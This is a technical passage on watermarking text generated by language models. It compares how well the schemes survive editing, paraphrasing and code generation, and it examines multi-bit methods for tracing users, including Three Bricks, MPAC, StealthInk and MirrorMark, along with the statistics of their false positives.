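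| Scheme | Unedited | Half the words deleted | Half replaced by synonyms | Paraphrased | Change in overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 93% | 7% | 8% | 57% | 20% |
| SynthID-Text | 95% | 12% | 10% | 71% | 9.3% |
| TextSeal, consulting a model | 95% | 15% | 12% | 66% | 9.3% |
| ConcordMark, consulting a model | 96% | 34% | 48% | 82% | 5.1% |
| RotationFirst | 91% | 53% | 40% | 69% | 2.1% |

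The three earlier schemes used windows of three tokens. If half the tokens change at random, about 6 percent remain usable at that width, compared with 25 percent for a one-token window. ConcordMark keeps more tokens usable by starting with a window of one or two tokens. It widens the window when the same one keeps recurring, which avoids much of the repetition that makes short fixed windows harmful. RotationFirst treats synonyms as the same unit, so some substitutions leave its windows unchanged.

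The results depend on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, RotationFirst detected 86 percent of unedited English answers and 57 percent of paraphrased ones, fewer than any of the three earlier schemes. ConcordMark kept its lead. The Gumbel-max results may be too low, because the comparison did not use the Gamma test.

Paraphrasing did far more damage in the TextSeal2 experiments. After Llama-3.2-3B had paraphrased the answers, Sander and colleagues detected only 3 percent of TextSeal answers and 6 percent of TextSeal2 answers at a false positive rate of 10⁻³. The stricter threshold explains only part of the gap with AutoMark's 66 percent for TextSeal. If scores were normally distributed, detecting 3 percent at 10⁻³ would correspond to detecting only about 13 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The two studies also used different paraphrasing models, prompts and detectors. A paraphraser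 does less damage when it leaves more runs of words intact, so the detection rate after paraphrasing in one study is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Detection declined more predictably when tokens were replaced at random. Replacing a tenth of the tokens cut TextSeal2's detection rate from 92 percent to 64 percent, and replacing a fifth cut it to 27 percent. Sander and colleagues also estimated how heavily a text had been edited by merging keys with windows of different widths and measuring how much faster the signal faded for the wider ones. With 12 percent of tokens replaced, the estimate from 1,000 answers was 11.7 percent. For a single 200-token answer, the method is informative only up to about 5 percent replacement.

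### Code

In their December 2025 study, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues compared schemes by p-value instead of by detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. They found that under ordinary sampling, Gumbel-max offered the best balance between detection and text quality, ahead of several newer schemes. The others improved with beam search, which develops several candidate continuations at once and keeps the best.

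Most schemes did poorly on code because a rewritten program must still work, which leaves few free choices. Smaller models did better than larger ones on code, although larger models preserved meaning better overall. The study attributes the stronger watermarks of small and medium-sized models to their higher entropy.

Programs written from scratch are also hard to mark. Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B solve 500 Python problems in at most 512 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, they detected 60 percent of the solutions with TextSeal2 and 42 percent with TextSeal. For prose from the same model, TextSeal2 detected 91 percent of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

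## Carrying a message and tracing a user

### One secret vector for every message

The watermarks described so far show only that a text came from a particular model. To find out which customer generated a piece of propaganda, or which version of the model wrote it, the operator needs a multi-bit watermark, which carries one of several messages. Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, note that with such a watermark the operator doesn't have to store everything its users generate.

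The simplest method gives each message its own key. The detector tests the text with every key and picks the message with the lowest p-value. This works for any watermark whose detection test gives a p-value, but M messages require M detections. With 1,000 users and LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the detector would generate 32 million pseudorandom numbers for each token of the text.

Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by using one secret vector per token for all messages. For message m, they shift the vector by m places, so token number x gets entry x + m, wrapping around at the end. They describe this as a special case of a technique from a 1999 system for monitoring video broadcasts.

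Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, and there are five messages. At the first position, the secret numbers are 0.10, 0.90, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.70, which give Gumbel-max scores of 0.1, 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.2. The text contains token 3, so message 0 gets entry 3, which is 0.4, message 1 gets entry 4, and message 2 wraps around to entry 0. Shifting the list by three places gives the scores for all five messages in order. At the second position, the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 1.9, and the text contains token 1, so the detector shifts the list by one place.

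| | Message 0 | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, shifted by 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Second token, shifted by 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

The detector picks message 3. It has generated only one vector per token, regardless of the number of messages, M. The vector must have an entry for every token in the vocabulary and a different shift for every message, so its length is the larger of M and the vocabulary size. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the scheme can encode up to 32,000 messages without a longer vector than the ordinary watermark uses.

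### The correction for many messages

The lowest of many p-values is often small by chance. If the M tests are independent, the probability that at least one of them gives a p-value of p or less on unmarked text is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

Three Bricks uses this as the p-value of the whole search. In the example, message 3 alone has a p-value of 0.08, and the correction for five messages raises it to 0.33. With 1,000 users, an overall false positive rate of 10⁻⁶ requires a rate of about 10⁻⁹ for each user's test.

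The tests are only approximately independent, because two messages can use the same secret number when the same window recurs with a different next token. But the probability that at least one of M events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so M × p is a safe p-value whether or not the tests are independent. At p = 10⁻⁹ and M = 1,000, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a million.

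Correcting for the number of users raises the detection threshold only a little. Suppose a text has 150 scored tokens and the greenlist share is one quarter, so that unmarked text would contain about 37 green tokens on average. At an overall false-positive rate of 10⁻⁶, detection requires 65 green tokens with one key, 73 with 1,000 users, and 84 with a billion users.

### The tracing experiment

Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts with Guanaco-7b. The texts averaged 149 tokens, and the watermarks had the same strengths as in the earlier robustness table, with h = 4. To study larger groups, they added users who had written nothing. The table gives the share of texts that the detector both flagged and attributed to the right user.

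| Number of users | Gumbel-max, FPR 10⁻³ | Greenlist, FPR 10⁻³ | Gumbel-max, FPR 10⁻⁶ | Greenlist, FPR 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 73% | 51% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 68% | 46% | 55% |

Almost all of the loss comes from the stricter threshold for each user. Each test must reach 10⁻⁷ both with 10,000 users at 10⁻³ and with 10 users at 10⁻⁶. With 10 users, the accuracy was 61 percent for Gumbel-max and 69 percent for the greenlist, within a percentage point of the results with 10,000 users. Some texts were also too short to trace. Even if every token is green, a greenlist text needs at least 15 scored tokens to reach 10⁻⁹, and the shortest texts had four tokens.

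The paper also says that the detector identifies the source half the time among 100,000 users at 10⁻⁶, but its table stops at 10,000. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), repeats the claim and the table. Extending the table's trend to 100,000 users gives about 50 percent for the greenlist and 41 percent for Gumbel-max. The claim is therefore plausible for the greenlist, though 100,000 may also be a mistake for 10,000, where the two results average 50 percent.

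At this scale, the detector never attributed a flagged text to the wrong user, as expected with this threshold. The other users' secret numbers have almost no connection with the text, so the chance that any of them passes is about one in a million per text, or 0.1 expected cases in 100,000 texts. With an overall false-positive rate of 10⁻³, some innocent user would be expected to pass the threshold in up to 100 of those texts, although the real author's p-value would often be lower still.

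The experiment used only unedited texts. Someone who expects to be traced has a reason to edit the text, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an investigator would achieve.

### Messages too long to enumerate

An operator can number 10,000 users with only 14 bits, but may want the message to include a date, a model version or a readable name. Yoo and colleagues estimate that a five-character username takes at least 35 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so a 32-bit message requires a vector of about 4.3 billion entries for every token.

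In the paper's tests, lengthening the message from 16 to 24 bits increased generation time with cyclic shifts from 14 to 50 seconds per text. This slowdown is avoidable for Gumbel-max, because a random generator that can jump to any entry could produce only the stretch that one message uses. The detector would still have to compute billions of scores.

Their own scheme, MPAC, makes each token carry only a small part of the message. It writes an eight-bit message as four digits from 0 to 3. At each token, the hash of the window selects one of these digits and divides the vocabulary into four lists, numbered 0 to 3. If the selected digit is 2, the tokens on list 2 get the greenlist bonus. For each digit, the detector counts the tokens from each list and takes the number of the list with the most. A 32-bit message needs 64 counts instead of 4.3 billion scores. Generation took about eight seconds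 at every message length.

Yoo and colleagues compared the schemes on 250-token news texts from LLaMA-2-7B by bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector recovers. Guessing gives 50 percent. MPAC did better on long messages, but bit accuracy is misleading for tracing a user, since a user number with one wrong bit belongs to someone else. The table also includes estimates of how often the detector recovered the whole message.

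| Message length | MPAC, bits | MPAC, whole messages | Cyclic shift, bits | Cyclic shift, whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.6% | 93% | 97.9% | 96% |
| 16 bits | 95.1% | about 54% | 90.5% | about 81% |
| 24 bits | 89.9% | about 14% | 77.5% | about 55% |

Only the 93 percent figure was measured directly. With cyclic shifts, a wrong message still has about half its bits right by chance, so recovering 77.5 percent of bits implies recovering 55 percent of whole messages. The variation between texts reported by Yoo and colleagues fits this estimate. The MPAC estimates assume that its digits fail independently, and they would be somewhat higher if errors cluster in certain texts. The cyclic-shift column is for Gumbel-max. At 8 bits, a greenlist version of cyclic shifts also beat MPAC, recovering 99.5 percent of bits.

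Cyclic shifts seem better for picking one user from a list short enough for a computer to search. MPAC's partial answers are more useful for narrowing down a search or as input to an error-correcting code. When its detector returned 16 candidate messages instead of one, the best had 95.9 percent of its 24 bits right.

Yoo and colleagues also combined the two ideas by splitting a message into four blocks, assigning each token to a block, and using cyclic shifts within each block. For 32 bits, this requires 256 scores per block. Bit accuracy was 87.1 percent, the same as MPAC's, but the errors fall into four large blocks instead of sixteen small digits. By the same reasoning as before, about 30 percent of whole messages would be correct, compared with 3 percent for MPAC.

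The trace that watermarked training text leaves in a new model can also carry a message. Fernandez reports in his thesis that the message could be read from the output of a model fine-tuned on MPAC-marked text, though longer messages were harder to recover. In principle, a developer could use this to find out which customer's account had supplied the training data.

### Error correction, hidden marks and mirrored numbers

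An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can repair some errors. Qu and colleagues (2024) used one in a scheme that also spreads blocks of the message over the tokens. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared that scheme with Three Bricks, MPAC and its own method on 24-bit messages in 200-token texts. Qu and colleagues' scheme recovered 99.9 percent of the bits but raised the text's median perplexity from 8 to 43, a severe loss of quality.

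Three Bricks did worst, with 61 percent of bits right. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected 66 percent of texts, against 98.5 percent for MPAC. Reading one message took 113 seconds instead of 0.01, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that a 48-bit message would take 1.85 billion seconds, or 59 years. The speed problem is real, but the accuracy figures are doubtful because Three Bricks recovered only 42 percent of bits after paraphrasing, when random guessing should recover 50. This suggests a systematic fault in the implementation or in the choice of messages.

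StealthInk sets the probability of one stretch of the shuffled vocabulary to zero and raises other probabilities so that each token's average probability over shuffles stays the same. The message determines which stretch is forbidden, and the detector looks for the stretch whose tokens appear least often in the text. Jiang and colleagues also tested forgery, which is more dangerous when a watermark identifies a user, because a forger could frame someone else. They had an attacker learn each watermark's patterns from 30,000 responses. With a one-bit message and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the detectors accepted 29 percent of the forged texts in one collection for StealthInk, 60 percent for MPAC and 97 percent for Qu and colleagues' scheme. They left Three Bricks out because its detection rate was too low.

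MajorMark, introduced by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, reduces the damage to the text by making more of the vocabulary green. It divides the vocabulary into one part per message bit and favours the parts that hold the majority bit. For the message 110111, five of the six parts are green. The detector counts the tokens in each part and sorts the parts into a frequent and an infrequent group. It needs two passes over the text, one for each possible majority bit, whereas cyclic shifts need a score for every possible message. An all-ones message would make every token green and leave no watermark, so the operator must exclude it.

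*MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, January 2026) keeps the Gumbel-max rule but changes how the message alters the secret numbers. It uses r for one value of a bit and 1 − r for the other. Both are uniform, so the watermark remains distortion-free. A token that had probability one half contributes 1.5 on average to the right message's score. It contributes about 1 to a wrong message's score with cyclic shifts, as in unmarked text, but only 0.5 with mirroring, so the right message stands out more. For messages of several bits, *MirrorMark* reflects r around evenly spaced points, which cannot make every wrong message an exact opposite of the right one.

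With the same Gumbel-max sampler, MirrorMark recovered more bits than Three Bricks, and its lead tended to grow with the number of bits. This is the best test of the cyclic shift because the two methods differed in nothing else. Jiang and colleagues also compared newer schemes on 36-bit messages in 400-token texts. Perplexity without a watermark was 7.1.

| Scheme | Perplexity | Bits right, unedited | With 20% unmarked text | Paraphrased |
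|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAC | 8.8 | 96.0% | 90.0% | 57.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | 32.5 | 100% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| StealthInk | 6.6 | 92.0% | 84.5% | 56.7% |
| MirrorMark, Gumbel-max | 6.8 | 98.9% | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The 61.4 percent for Qu and colleagues' scheme conflicts with the StealthInk study, which measured 99.9 percent with the same share of unmarked text, though for shorter messages. After paraphrasing, none of the schemes could identify a user. The detector still found 58 percent of the paraphrased MirrorMark texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, so an operator would often know that its model had written a text but not for which user.

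### False detections with many users

Schemes that read a message piece by piece are also prone to false alarms. MPAC's detector, for example, picks the most frequent colour for each digit even in unmarked text. With 32 bits and 250 tokens, these colours cover about 95 tokens on average, whereas a binomial test with a share of one quarter assumes an average of 62.5. A typical unmarked text would therefore get a p-value of a few in a million. Multiplying the p-value by the 4.3 billion possible messages, as in the Three Bricks bound, makes the test valid again, but detecting a watermark then takes far more evidence.

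Yoo and colleagues recognised this bias and set their thresholds using about 100,000 unmarked texts. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the detection rate fell from 99.4 percent without a message to 95.1 percent with an 8-bit message and 79.3 percent with a 32-bit message.

Jiang and colleagues also calibrated MirrorMark on unmarked text. A threshold meant to give 1 percent false alarms worked on new texts of the same length. But when they applied a threshold set on 400-token texts to 200-token texts, the Gumbel-max version's false-alarm rate rose to 13 percent in one setting and 83 percent in another. Adjusting for length fixed this, but not the errors from changing the number of message parts. An operator would have to calibrate MirrorMark separately for each message format, whereas the Three Bricks correction needs no calibration.

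Error correction can increase false alarms, because a decoder that accepts any valid codeword may turn unmarked text into one. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a remedy from the earlier scheme BREW, which assigns each block of text a codeword in advance, accepts the block only if the decoder recovers exactly that codeword, and flags the text if enough blocks match. But if the user is unknown, the detector would have to repeat the test for each candidate, which would again require the correction for many tests.

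Another option is to reserve some tokens for detection alone, using a key common to all users. The false positive rate for detection then no longer depends on the number of users, and the detector can recognise a text even when it cannot read the message. However, detection then uses fewer tokens. If half of 150 tokens are reserved, 39 of those 75 (52 percent) must be green for a false positive rate of 10⁻⁶. Searching all 150 tokens for one of 1,000 users requires 49 percent to be green, and searching for one of a billion users requires 56 percent. Reserving half the tokens therefore makes detection easier only when the number of users is very large, and identifying the user still requires a separate test on the remaining tokens.

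None of these methods removes the problem of unlucky keys. Under a fixed master key, some users' shifts will favour common phrases by chance. Across thousands of users, the overall false alarm rate should average out, but the false accusations would fall repeatedly on the same few people.
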